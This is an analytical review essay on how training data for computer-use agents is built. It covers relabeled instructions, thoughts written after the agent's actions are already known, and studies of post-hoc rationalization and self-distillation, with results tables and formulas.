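The rewriting works against this. The prompt tells the model to add the text of buttons, the type of each action and the order of the steps, because dictating a run is the quickest way to make an agent repeat it. In one example, where the goal is to rename a recording, the explorer pointlessly copied and pasted the old name before typing the new one. All three versions of the instruction include those steps, so an agent that only typed the new name would have lost marks. In another example, a request to look through the sections of a note-taking app becomes an instruction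 to open the sidebar and tap the back arrow, which loses the original purpose even though the prompt says to preserve it.

Student models trained on HATS data solve 22.6% to 24.4% of AndroidWorld tasks, depending on the model, compared with 11.3% to 14.8% with OS-Genesis data. Unlike OS-Genesis, HATS also steers exploration towards actions whose meaning is unclear from the screen, so the gain doesn't come from the instructions alone.

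A separate test measures the effect of the rewriting alone. Over three rounds, the average match rose from 0.26 to 0.40, after a dip to 0.19 in the first, and the student's success rate rose from 16.00% to 23.07%. This is weak evidence, because the paper reports using 20 test tasks for such comparisons, and none of the four success rates is possible in a single pass over 20 tasks. The last two fit 3 out of 14 and 3 out of 13. The default version of HATS also scores 50.8% in the other component tests, compared with 23.07% at the end of this one. More specific instructions may well help, if only by making the data more accurate, but the size of the effect is unclear.

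A student model trained on directions learns to find and click the button that the instruction names. This skill is useful, and small models often lack it, but the training doesn't give the student practice at deciding where to look.

### A labeler that may not mention exploration

Zhang and colleagues control their labeler in the opposite way. Their agent plays Craftax-Classic, a Minecraft-like game, and sees only the 7 × 7 squares around it, so it has to walk around to find wood, water or iron. Qwen3-8B reads a text version of each stretch of play and writes instructions that the agent supposedly completed. The prompt forbids instructions about movement or exploration and bans the words "move", "explore", "navigate" and "go to".

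The student learns by reinforcement learning instead of imitation. Its reward depends on how similar the instruction's text is to a text description of what just happened, so a false claim by the labeler doesn't automatically count as a success. Without any reward from the game, the agent learned to complete about 10 of the game's 22 standard instructions at least sometimes, with an average success rate of 33.1%. The other methods, including one trained on the game's true rewards, learned fewer than four.

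The ban on exploratory instructions could raise or lower the share of search in the data. In our menu example, suppose the explorer opens the three menus in random order until it finds the setting, and the labeler would normally describe any run that needed all three as "look through the menus". Among the remaining runs, labeled "find the setting", a third of the menu clicks open the wrong menu. If the labeler may not write "look through the menus", it has to label the long runs "find the setting" too. Half the menu clicks under that instruction are then wrong, so the student gets more examples of carrying on after a bad guess.

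But this only works if the agent finds something before the stretch of play ends. If the explorer gives up after checking two menus and finding nothing, the run has no permissible label, so the builder loses it or the labeler invents an achievement. Only searches that have already succeeded stay in the data under a useful name. The agent also never gets an instruction to explore for its own sake.

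Zhang and colleagues don't compare versions with and without the ban, so we can't say which effect is larger. They also use reinforcement learning, so their game results are a poor guide to students that imitate web data.

### Comparing the instructions with human ones

One way to check whether relabeled instructions resemble real requests is to compare them with human-written tasks. Wang and colleagues plotted their synthetic tasks from SynthAgent and WebArena's test tasks on a map that places similar texts close together. The two sets were spread similarly, which shows that they cover similar topics. The map doesn't measure how often an instruction gives away a location, and WebArena's tasks come from people designing a benchmark, who may not write like ordinary users.

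Agents' scores provide a rougher comparison. Pahuja and colleagues generated 100 new test tasks with Explorer and had several models attempt them on live sites:

| Model | Explorer's tasks solved (%) | Human-written tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.0 | 25.3 |
| Phi-3.5V, untrained | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Phi-3.5V, trained on Explorer | 17.0 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, untrained | 6.0 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, trained on Explorer | 18.0 | 19.3 |

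Training raised Qwen2-VL-7B's score by 12 points on Explorer's own tasks and by about 5 on the human-written ones, as one would expect if the two kinds of instruction differed. Phi-3.5V's gains on the two were almost equal. The two tests use different websites and judge success differently, so neither result is strong evidence either way.

GPT-4o solved only 16% of the new tasks when it started from the finished instruction, even though it had produced Explorer's runs and more than half of those had passed the verifier. Some of the failures may be due to websites that had changed or that block automated visitors, and Pahuja and colleagues don't say whether the test tasks came from verified runs. Still, the result is consistent with Hindsight Supervised Learning, where the labeler was much better at recognizing completed tasks than at doing them.

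## How are an agent's thoughts written after its actions are known?

Builders also often write an agent's thoughts after its actions are known, usually because nobody recorded any at the time. *PC Agent* (2024) describes an agent that makes PowerPoint presentations and learned from 133 recordings of people using their computers. The recorder stores each action with a screenshot from about a tenth of a second earlier, so the picture shows what the person was looking at when they decided. But it stores a click as little more than coordinates, such as (717, 387). GPT-4o first identifies from the screenshot that this click was on TripAdvisor's search box. In a second pass, it writes that the person clicked to find highly rated restaurants near the Eiffel Tower, which may well be true, though nobody asked them.

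### Do the thoughts help?

Dataset builders add thoughts to trajectories because they expect a model trained to reason before acting to act better. In *VideoAgentTrek*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) extract training data from tutorial videos and justify adding thoughts by citing gains reported by AGUVIS, OpenCUA and UI-TARS, three other projects that train models to operate software.

The cleanest test would be to train the same model on the same runs with and without thoughts. *Mobile-Agent-v3.5* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a rougher comparison. Its family of agents was trained in a "thinking" version, which writes out its reasoning before each action, and an "instruct" version, which doesn't. The table gives the scores of both versions at 8 and 32 billion parameters.

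| Benchmark | 8B, no thoughts | 8B, thoughts | 32B, no thoughts | 32B, thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified (desktop) | 52.3 | 52.9 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| WindowsAgentArena (desktop) | 31.7 | 35.1 | 44.8 | 44.1 |
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 69.0 | 71.6 | 69.8 | 69.8 |
| OSWorld-MCP (desktop, with software tools) | 41.8 | 38.8 | 47.6 | 43.8 |
| MobileWorld (phone, with software tools) | 41.8 | 33.3 | 46.8 | 42.8 |
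| WebVoyager (websites) | 69.9 | 78.1 | – | 82.1 |
| Online-Mind2Web (websites) | 41.7 | 48.6 | – | – |

The smaller agent browses websites better with thoughts, but it does worse on the two benchmarks where it can also call software tools. The larger agent gains nothing on any of the five benchmarks that both versions took. Xu and colleagues cite a rise on WebVoyager from 69.9 to 82.1 as evidence for thoughts, but that compares the small model without thoughts to the large model with them. At equal size the gain is 8.2 points. So whether thoughts help, and by how much, depends on the task and the model. The comparison doesn't test whether it matters when the training thoughts were written.

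Thoughts also serve as memory. *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (He, Jin and Liu, 2025) presents PC Agent-E, a successor to PC Agent. At each step, the agent sees the current screenshot and a text log of its earlier thoughts and actions, but no earlier screenshots. If it opens the File menu and finds nothing useful, it has no later record of that unless it wrote it in a thought.

### What the annotator has in view

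Pipelines differ in how much of the run they show the annotator. Two other pipelines to compare are *EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which trains an agent to use desktop programs, and *Embodied-Reasoner* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which trains one to find and move objects in simulated rooms.

Every annotator in the table receives the current screen or a description of it. The entries for PC Agent, PC Agent-E and VideoAgentTrek are based on their published prompts, those for EvoCUA on its pseudocode, and the rest on the papers' descriptions of their methods.

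| Pipeline | Past | Chosen action | Next screen | Later actions | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC Agent | earlier thoughts and actions | yes | no | yes | only through the last action, "finish" or "fail" |
| PC Agent-E | earlier thoughts and actions | yes | no | no | no |
| VideoAgentTrek | a minute of speech | yes | yes | only if the next minute of speech mentions them | only if the speech mentions it |
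| EvoCUA | earlier thoughts and actions | yes | no | no | no, but recovery runs include the cause of an earlier failure |
| Mobile-Agent-v3.5 | notes on progress, memory and errors | yes | yes, to inform the following step | no | no |
| Embodied-Reasoner | earlier screens, thoughts and actions | yes | no | no | no |
| **The student, at test time** | yes | no | no | no | no |

PC Agent gives its annotator the most context, including the person's later actions. Its paper describes past, present and future context as crucial for reconstructing what the person was thinking. PC Agent-E leaves out the later actions, and its paper doesn't compare the two prompts.

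Later actions can legitimately help an annotator recognize exploration. If someone opens File and closes it again, an annotator that sees both clicks can tell that the person was looking around. PC Agent's prompt has the annotator consider whether an action that seems unrelated to the task might be exploration, and it includes sample thoughts for such cases. In one, a person can't find a save option in the window and guesses that it might be under File. Without the later actions, an annotator may instead invent a firm reason for opening the wrong menu, but seeing them also shows it which menu was the right one.

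VideoAgentTrek extracted about 1.5 million steps from 39,000 videos and used GPT-5 to write a thought for each. GPT-5 gets the screens before and after the action, and the speech from a minute before to a minute after. If these videos are about 11 minutes long, the average for the collection, the minute of speech after an action extends through the next three or four actions. The prompt contains no task, so the narrator's words are the best clue to what the person wanted. But the narrator usually knows the program, and the model trained on these thoughts doesn't receive the narration.

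The prompt also tells GPT-5 to summarize in the thought what changes on the screen. This is reasonable for predictable changes, such as a menu opening when it is clicked. But a closed menu doesn't show which items it contains, so a thought that lists them trains the student to state facts it can't infer from the screen.

Mobile-Agent-v3.5 uses the next screen more carefully. A model compares the screens before and after an action and judges whether the action worked. This judgment is then used in the *following* step, as progress or as an error to correct. By then the student can also see the new screen, so it could have made the same judgment.

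### How much do the late thoughts contribute?

The best-known results from these pipelines provide little evidence about the effect of retrofitted thoughts. With the video data, Lu and colleagues raised their agent's success rate on OSWorld-Verified from 9.3% to 15.8%. The agent without that data lacked the videos' actions and screens as well as the thoughts, so the thoughts could have contributed much of the gain or none.

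To build PC Agent-E, He and colleagues started with 312 human runs and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet reconstruct the thoughts behind the actions. Training Qwen2.5-VL-72B on these runs raised its success rate on 141 Windows tasks from 14.9% to 17.2%, or about three tasks. The finished agent reached 36.0%, but only after they added nine more examples for every human step. For these, Claude was given the task, the screen and the history, and wrote its own thought and action without seeing what the person did next, so nine-tenths of the examples contain thoughts written before the action.

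These ordinary thoughts may not explain the large gain, because they came with ten times as much data and with actions that Claude chose. Training on the same number of complete runs by Claude gave only 26.2%, which suggests that the human runs were a good source of starting points. He and colleagues also looked at 50 runs in which the trained agent succeeded and the untrained one had failed. They attribute most of the improvement to better planning, including noticing and correcting mistakes, and saw no significant gain in knowledge of the programs. However, nobody carried out Claude's alternative actions, so if one was a mistake, such as opening the wrong menu, the data doesn't show what would have happened next.

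### EvoCUA, step by step

Xue and colleagues call their method Hindsight Reasoning Generation. Their annotator goes through a finished run from beginning to end, and its prompt depends on the step:

1. **Goal clarification.** At the first step, the annotator gets the instruction, the screenshot and the action. Writing in the first person, it describes the screen, restates the task, outlines a plan and justifies the action.
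2. **Observation.** At each middle step, it gets the instruction, the earlier thoughts and actions, the current screenshot and the action. It writes what has changed and why the action is needed, and it has to refer to buttons by name or description, never by pixel coordinates.
3. **Reflection.** Some runs recover from an earlier failure. For the first step of such a run, the annotator also gets the cause of that failure. The thought has to begin with the word "Reflection", explain what went wrong and lead into a new plan.
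4. **Checking before stopping.** At the last step, the annotator gets the instruction, the earlier thoughts and actions and the final screenshot. It has to point to visible evidence that the agent has completed the task, or failed, before the agent stops.

After each step, the algorithm adds the new thought and its action to the history for the next prompt. No prompt contains a later screen or a later action, although Xue and colleagues describe the finished run as "known future information". The only advance information the annotator gets is the action it has to explain, the fact that the run ends at the last step, and, in recovery runs, the cause of failure.

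To make a recovery run, Xue and colleagues find the step that ruined a failed run, restore the computer to its state just before that step, and sample new attempts until one succeeds. These runs are unusual because they start from a screen on which the mistake hasn't happened.

Suppose an agent looked for Soft Wrap under Tools and got lost in a series of dialogs. The recovery run starts with every menu closed, and its first thought is that looking under Tools didn't work. This is a useful lesson if the student's history includes the visit to Tools. Otherwise, the student learns to rule out a menu because of an attempt that isn't in its input. The algorithm gives the annotator an empty history at the start of such a run, which suggests that the student's history also omits the visit, although the student's input could differ.

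A later training stage handles this better. It starts from the screen *after* a mistake and trains the agent to prefer a thought in which it notices the unexpected screen and plans a remedy, rather than its original next move. The thought is still retrofitted, because the annotator gets the correct action from a successful run, but the evidence of the mistake is now on the screen. According to the pseudocode, however, the remedy is the action the agent should have taken one step earlier. That works if the agent opened Tools and can still click View, but not if a dialog is now covering the menus.

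Stopping should have its own prompt because agents often misjudge when to stop. Lu and colleagues' video data has no stop actions, and after they added it, their agent's accuracy on stop actions in a single-step test fell from 58.8% to 23.7%. When He and colleagues raised PC Agent-E's step limit from 30 to 50, its success rate fell from 36.0% to 31.4%, mainly because it kept working after finishing the task and undid the result.

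But another of EvoCUA's rules could teach the agent to give up too soon. When a task turns out to be impossible, the builders delete all the intermediate actions from the training example and keep only the reasoning and the final report of failure. If an agent opens every menu in an editor and finds no Soft Wrap option, it has good reason to report failure. Once those steps are deleted, the training example shows an agent reporting failure without having looked.

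EvoCUA's final agent solved 56.7% of OSWorld-Verified tasks. The retrofitted thoughts are used in an early training stage with about 1,000 runs. That stage added 2.6 percentage points for one base model and 2.1 for another, but it also teaches the agent its set of actions and its output format, so it is unknown how much of this small gain came from the thoughts.

### Making a late thought read like an early one

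All these pipelines place the thought before the action, and their prompts have the annotator write in the first person, as the agent, so that the thought fits there. PC Agent-E's prompt includes the instruction "Write as if you are thinking in real-time before taking the action" and forbids hindsight. The annotator can easily follow this rule because it isn't shown later screens or actions.

Some rules keep the thoughts from mentioning things the student won't have. Builders often draw a red circle or arrow on the screenshot to show the annotator where the click landed, and the prompts forbid any mention of these marks, which the student's copy doesn't have.

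VideoAgentTrek's prompt similarly tells the annotator not to mention transcripts or frames, but here the annotator can still use information from them without naming the source. If the narrator says that Soft Wrap is under View, the annotator can write "Soft Wrap is under View" as though the agent had always known. PC Agent's annotator is also allowed to use later actions as context, as long as it doesn't explicitly state the next one. This prevents the most obvious giveaways, but a thought can still reveal where the target is without naming the next click.

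The order of the output can create the same impression. In *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026), the annotator sees the full successful run, but the annotation prompt requires the reasoning to come before the action. The output then reads as if the annotator were still deciding what to do.

Rules about tone may do more damage than rules about sources. PC Agent's prompt requires confidence and bans phrases like "it seems", and VideoAgentTrek's prompt also rules out hedging. These rules keep thoughts short and clear when the reason for an action is obvious, but when the action was a guess, an accurate thought needs the hedge. "Soft Wrap might be under View" gives the agent a reason to look elsewhere if the option isn't there, while "Soft Wrap is under View" doesn't. PC Agent's examples of exploratory thoughts contain "maybe" and "I guess", so its annotator gets conflicting guidance on steps that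 were guesses.

### One click, three levels of access

In the Soft Wrap run, the agent opens the File and Edit menus, then opens View and clicks Soft Wrap. Suppose an annotator has to write the thought that precedes the click on View. The annotator's prompt contains the instruction "turn on Soft Wrap", the earlier steps and the current screen, with all menus closed. The thoughts below are invented, but each is a natural response to that prompt.

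| The annotator also has | Its thought before the click on View | Could the student know this? |
|---|---|---|
| the click | "Soft Wrap wasn't under File or Edit. It affects how text is displayed, so I'll try View." | yes |
| the click and the next screen | "I'll open View to bring up the Soft Wrap option." | no, the menu is still closed |
| the whole run | "Soft Wrap is in the View menu. I'll open it and turn the option on." | no |

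The second and third thoughts contain the same hidden information because the option appears as soon as the menu opens. If the option were in a submenu, the next screen might show only an item called "Appearance", and only the annotator who could see the whole run would know to open it.

Seeing the next screen could help an annotator write a better thought for the earlier click on File. An annotator given only the click might claim that Soft Wrap is a document setting and belongs under File, particularly if it is prompted to sound confident. With the next screen, which shows that this is wrong, it could instead write "I'll check File first". It could also misuse the screen by writing "File won't have it, but I'll look anyway", which no sensible agent would think before opening the menu. So the annotator needs to be shown that the click was a guess, but it shouldn't include the result in the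 thought.

The first row is also more optimistic than it looks, because an annotator that sees only the click doesn't have to write a tentative thought. It can infer from the click that View is probably right and state this as a fact.

### When the action gives the answer away

How safe that inference is depends on who chose the actions. If the builder kept only the training runs from the three-menu example that went straight to the right menu, an annotator that explains each click with confidence is always right about those runs, but a student that adopts the same confidence on a new site will often be wrong.

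Embodied-Reasoner comes close to this case. Its annotator, GPT-4o, gets only the past, the current view and the upcoming action, which is about as little as any annotator in the table gets. But the actions come from a program that reads the simulator's data on where every object is. To find a hidden keychain, the program looks up which drawer contains it and produces the shortest route, which is to go to the room, go to the drawer, open it and pick up the keychain. GPT-4o then has to explain why a robot that has never seen the keychain would walk straight to that drawer. Weihs and colleagues' teacher had the same access to hidden information, though it didn't have to give reasons.

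The program can also add unsuccessful visits, for example to a side table, a desk and a sofa before the drawer. But most of the 1,128 runs in the first training stage had little or no searching. Zhang and colleagues report that the resulting agent couldn't respond properly when an object wasn't where it looked. If it opened a refrigerator and found no egg, it might answer "egg does not exist" instead of searching elsewhere.

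Zhang and colleagues then had this agent attempt new tasks many times with more randomness, and trained a new agent on 6,246 runs that succeeded, most of them after several search attempts. In these runs, the agent wrote its thoughts before it knew what it would find. The average run in the data grew from 4.1 actions to 7.3, and they observed the new agent planning to search several places in order of priority. We can't attribute the change to the thoughts alone, because the runs also contained more searching and there were over five times as many of them. But this does show that restricting what the annotator sees isn't enough if whoever chose the actions already knew the answer.

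### Sampling a thought without the action

Qin, Ye and colleagues take the restriction one step further in *UI-TARS* (2025) with a method called thought bootstrapping. Without seeing the recorded action, the annotator uses the information available at that point to write a thought and pick an action. It does this several times, and the builder keeps a thought that leads to the recorded action. This excludes justifications invented to fit a known click, because the annotator has to choose the click based on the thought.

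If $q$ is the annotator's probability, $g$ the instruction, $h$ the history including the current screen, and $a$ the recorded action, the kept thoughts $z$ follow Bayes' rule:

$$q(z \mid g, h, a) = \frac{q(z \mid g, h)\; q(a \mid g, h, z)}{q(a \mid g, h)}$$

The first factor in the numerator is how likely the annotator was to have this thought anyway, and the second is how likely the thought was to lead to the action. The formula does not include any later screen or action.

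The average number of attempts needed to get a thought for a recorded action is 1 divided by the annotator's overall chance of choosing that action. Suppose an annotator looking for Soft Wrap opens View 60% of the time and File 5% of the time. A recorded click on View needs 1.7 attempts on average, and one on File needs 20. If the builder stops after ten attempts, almost every click on View gets a thought, but 60% of clicks on File don't. The method therefore works best on actions the annotator would have chosen anyway. Unusual first guesses are the most likely to be left without thoughts, and if the builder drops those steps, the data will be missing some of the agent's search.

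Bootstrapping also can't correct for selecting lucky runs. Suppose the annotator confidently names one of the three menus and is often wrong. If the builder has kept only direct hits, bootstrapping keeps a thought only when it names the menu that the run opened, so every remaining thought is right. The student then trains on the annotator's confident guesses with all the wrong ones removed.

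## Does reasoning written with the outcome in view help or harm the student?

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is a precursor of retrofitted rationales. It trains a language model on questions that have known answers but no worked solutions. The model reasons through each question, and STaR keeps the reasoning that reaches the right answer as training data. A question the model never gets right would add nothing to this data, so STaR puts the correct answer in the prompt as a hint, has the model write reasoning that leads to it, and removes the hint before training. Zelikman and colleagues called this step rationalization.

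An annotator that explains a recorded click does much the same thing, with the click as the answer. The student may then learn to write reasoning that the annotator could produce only because it already had the answer. In 2026, several groups tried to measure how much this matters and got conflicting results.

### Measuring the influence of a visible answer

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, make the case for harm. A writer that has both the question $Q$ and the answer $A$ draws its reasoning $R$ from $P(R \mid Q, A)$, while the student has to reason from $P(R \mid Q)$. They measure the writer's dependence on the answer in three ways:

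- Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that turn up in the reasoning. Words from the question don't count, and rare words count for more.
- Trajectory anchoring is how much more certain the writer is of each next word because it can see the answer.
- Probabilistic anchoring is how much easier the answer becomes to predict once a reader has the reasoning as well as the question.

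Trajectory anchoring uses entropy, $H$, which measures uncertainty about the next token (a word or piece of a word) and is zero when the model is certain:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t=1}^{|R|}\Big[H\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, R_{<t})\big) - H\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, A, R_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Here $R_{<t}$ is the reasoning so far. To save computation, Peng and colleagues sample this gap at five points in each text instead of at every token. The formula for probabilistic anchoring is

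$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{prob}} = \frac{\ell(A \mid Q, R) - \ell(A \mid Q)}{-\,\ell(A \mid Q)}$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token of the answer, and the result is cut off below 0 and above 1.

Trajectory anchoring averages over the whole thought, so it would barely register a single unsupported word, even though one such word can decide an agent's click. In the three-menu example, suppose an annotator writes "the setting is in menu B". Just before the letter, a writer that sees only closed menus has an entropy of 1.49 bits, because the chances are 50, 30 and 20%. A writer that has seen the open menu has an entropy of zero. If the other words are equally predictable for both writers, the difference averages only 0.05 bits per token over a 30-token thought.

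A high probabilistic score isn't always a fault either. Good reasoning is supposed to make its conclusion predictable, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge.

### Telling the writer to hide the answer

The natural remedy is to tell the writer not to give the answer away. Peng and colleagues tested this by having a strong model answer questions from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. A 4-billion-parameter model then wrote reasoning for each answer under several prompts. One prompt asked it to hide the answer, and a harsher version threatened punishment by "the Almighty Ruler" for any leak.

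The scores below run from 0 to 100. For trajectory and probabilistic anchoring, 0 is the level found in reasoning written without the answer, and 50 is the median of the four methods.

| Prompt for the writer | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Explain it, but hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| The same, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
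| Write a skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the writer to hide the answer slightly reduced the overlap in wording but raised trajectory anchoring from 47.5 to 52.5. Peng and colleagues compare this to trying not to think of a white bear, which requires keeping the bear in mind, but they haven't looked inside the model for such a mechanism.

The increase is modest, about 10% in the original units. When they repeated the analysis with an 8-billion-parameter model, the score rose only from 49.6 to 50.8. They also report that an earlier entropy measure seemed to show the same increase, but it didn't hold up in a cleaner rerun. It is safer to conclude that hiding the answer doesn't remove its influence than that hiding it makes the influence stronger. That is still a problem for annotation prompts that forbid hindsight but leave the outcome in view.

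The skeleton method gives the writer an outline to follow instead of the answer. The writer first drafts the outline, giving each line one of eight tags, such as "plan", "infer", "evaluate" or "backtrack", and a short description of the step without its result, such as "calculate the ratio" rather than "calculate 0.5". The writer then expands the outline into full reasoning. The answer stays visible throughout, so any reduction in its influence comes from the outline.

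Writers often forgot the tags or leaked results into the outline, so Peng and colleagues fine-tuned a large model to write skeletons properly and trained students on its output, which they call distilled skeletons. Finishing the outline before the reasoning seems to matter. When they mixed the two, the student's score on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended chat questions, dropped from 59.5 to 52.2.

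### What happened to the students

For the main test, they generated reasoning for 100,000 chat questions and trained several students on it. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, a model that already reasons before it answers. MultiChallenge tests models on long conversations, GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2025 has 30 competition mathematics problems.

| Training data | Arena-Hard | MultiChallenge | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
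|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Answer visible | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Answer visible, told to hide it | 51.5 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| The same, with threats | 52.8 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| Skeletons | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Distilled skeletons | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

On AIME, ordinary answer-visible training lowered the score from 70.0 to 33.3, or from 21 problems solved to 10. Distilled skeletons recovered about three of the 11 lost problems. The larger Qwen3-32B's score fell less, from 73.3 to 56.7, and distilled skeletons raised it to 59.2, a gain of less than one problem.

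Peng and colleagues argue that reasoning written from the answer teaches a confident, linear style that fails on unfamiliar problems. But they also note that their training questions, which came from chat, contain little competition-level mathematics. A reasoning model trained for four passes on 100,000 chat questions may get worse at mathematics even if the reasoning was written without the answer in view.

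Separating the two causes would require training a student on the same chat questions with forward reasoning, written before the answer, and testing it on AIME. The paper reports no such test on AIME, but it does make the comparison on Arena-Hard, using 16,000 training questions. Students scored 45.2 with forward reasoning and 44.0 with answer-visible reasoning. With a different teacher, the scores were 37.8 and 35.4. Hindsight therefore lowered scores by about one to two and a half points on questions similar to the training data, which is much less than half the score.

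In the same comparison, distilled skeletons beat forward reasoning by 6 to 10 points, even though their writer also had the answer. Writing with the answer known therefore doesn't necessarily produce bad training data.

The trained students all learned from chat questions, so the change of subject can't explain why those trained on distilled skeletons scored 10.9 points higher on AIME than those trained on ordinary answer-visible reasoning. That difference is about 30% of the total loss. The other 70% could come from the change of subject, the remaining hindsight or something else.

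Even the 30% is hard to attribute to hindsight alone, because the distilled data also came from a specially trained writer and taught the student to plan first. The published training objective for distilled skeletons includes the answer among the student's inputs. This may be a notation error, since it would recreate the mismatch the method is supposed to reduce.

### The same mathematics with and without the solution

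Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, make the comparison on AIME that Peng and colleagues did not. They gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 hard mathematics problems, with varying amounts of help, and counted how often it used ten words that tend to express doubt, including "wait", "maybe", "perhaps" and "check".

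| The model also had | Average score | Tokens per response | Doubt words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution's final write-up | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| The complete solution, with its reasoning | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

When the model saw the complete solution, it almost stopped expressing doubt. Much of the drop comes from shorter responses, but the rate also fell, from about 14 doubt words per 1,000 tokens to 5. Seeing only the final write-up raised the score a great deal but left most of the doubt in place. So how much information the model sees seems to matter, not just whether it sees any.

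Kim and colleagues then trained the same model on 800 correct responses of each kind. The base model scored 37.92% on AIME 2025. It scored 40.00% after training on responses written without help and 12.71% after training on responses written with the complete solution. The same pattern appeared on three other mathematics tests. All the responses were correct and about mathematics, so neither wrong answers nor a change of subject can explain the loss.

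Response length could still explain at least part of the result. The unaided responses averaged about 12,000 tokens and the guided ones about 2,000, so the student trained on guided responses also learned to end its reasoning early. The same concern applies to Peng and colleagues' AIME result. When their 4-billion-parameter writer model explained answers it could see, its reasoning averaged under 400 tokens. If the training data were similarly short, their students trained on very short reasoning for 100,000 questions before attempting competition mathematics.

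To test whether losing the doubt words causes the damage, Kim and colleagues trained a model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same task, and penalized it for using any of the ten words. Its performance fell, but by less than it did after training with a solution. This supports the idea that expressing doubt helps the model perform well, but the penalty also shortened the responses, which could explain some of the drop. Comparing guided and unguided reasoning of equal length would be a cleaner test.

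They found similar damage with on-policy self-distillation, in which a model learns from a better-informed copy of itself. The student writes a response $y$ using only the ordinary input $x$. The teacher, which here is the same model with extra information $c$, goes through the response and gives its own probabilities for each next token. Training then reduces the difference $D$ between the two:

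$$L = \sum_{j} D\Big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<j}),\ \pi(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<j})\Big)$$

With complete solutions as the extra information, the 7-billion-parameter model lost about 40% of its AIME 2024 score. Plain GRPO raised it slightly.

Yet other researchers had reported that self-distillation improves accuracy and shortens responses. Kim and colleagues attribute these results to narrower tasks. One chemistry dataset has only six main types of question, and one programming test used the same 131 problems for training and evaluation.

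In their own experiment, they varied the number of mathematics training problems. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation learned the training set quickly and made responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO even on the training problems. On new problems, it did worse than the untrained model, and the smallest training sets caused the largest drops.

An agent that works on the same few sites it trained on is closer to the chemistry case, since it doesn't need to voice doubt about a menu whose contents never change. An agent on a new site is closer to the varied mathematics problems, but while a student can in principle work out a mathematics answer from the question, it can't work out what is in a closed menu by reasoning alone.

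### Learning from the next screenshot

The best evidence that hindsight can help comes from phone agents. In *The Next Screenshot Knows*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that a demonstration records which button someone pressed, but the reason for pressing it often appears only on the next screen. In their opening example, Soft Wrap could plausibly be in the Edit or the View menu, and only opening one of them shows which.

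Their method, Gated Hindsight Distillation (GHD), is a form of on-policy self-distillation with the next screenshot as the extra information. Suppose the demonstration opens View. At that step, training goes as follows:

1. The student gets the instruction, the earlier steps and the current screen. It writes a thought and an action, such as "Soft Wrap is a document setting, so I'll open File" followed by a click on File.
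2. The teacher, the same model, also gets the screenshot of the open View menu. It goes through the student's response and gives its own probabilities for each token.
3. A gate checks whether the student's action was wrong and whether the teacher's most likely tokens add up to the demonstrated action, here a click on View.
4. If both are true, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's throughout the response, including the thought. Otherwise, this step adds no distillation.

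GRPO runs alongside and rewards responses that match the demonstrated action. At test time, the student has no teacher and no future screenshots.

GHD therefore trains on no retrofitted text, because the teacher writes no thoughts of its own and only corrects the student's wording as it goes. But GHD does train the student's reasoning with the outcome in view. Its loss uses two sets of probabilities, one with the outcome and one without, and Peng and colleagues use the same kind of pair for trajectory anchoring. They treat the gap as a measure of damage, whereas Li and colleagues use it as the training signal.

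The ablation used a 7-billion-parameter model on AndroidWorld:

| Training | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.13 |
| With the gate, but no next screenshot for the teacher | 47.84 |
| With up to three rounds of attempts as well | 49.56 |
| With the next screenshot as well (full GHD) | 52.73 |

The screenshot accounts for 3.17 of the 5.60 points gained, and the extra attempts account for 1.72. The remaining 0.71, from the gate, is probably noise. Without the screenshot, the teacher is the same model with the same input as the student, so their probabilities are identical and there is nothing to distil. Results for full GHD had a standard deviation of 1.51 points over three runs, so the screenshot's effect on this benchmark is plausible but not very precisely measured.

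The gains are much larger on AndroidLab, which has 138 tasks in nine apps. There, GHD raised the 7-billion-parameter model from 31.93% with GRPO to 43.10%, and an 8-billion-parameter model from 37.43% to 54.11%. The larger model still reached 51.93% without the extra attempts, so those attempts can't be the main reason for its gain.

### What the teacher needs to see

Li and colleagues also varied the information given to the teacher and kept the rest of the method fixed. These results are for the 8-billion-parameter model on AndroidWorld, with plain GRPO added for comparison.

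| Extra information for the teacher | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| No GRPO or distillation | 59.05 |
| GRPO only | 61.35 |
| The demonstrated action | 58.62 |
| The action and its recorded reasoning | 60.34 |
| The action, the reasoning and the next screenshot | 64.67 |
| The next screenshot only | 66.47 |

Giving the teacher only the right action did not help the student, which did slightly worse than with GRPO alone. The largest gain came from a teacher given the next screen, which shows what the action did. This fits the concern about rationalization, because a teacher with the answer can copy it without working out why it is right, while a teacher with the next screen has to connect what changed to the task.

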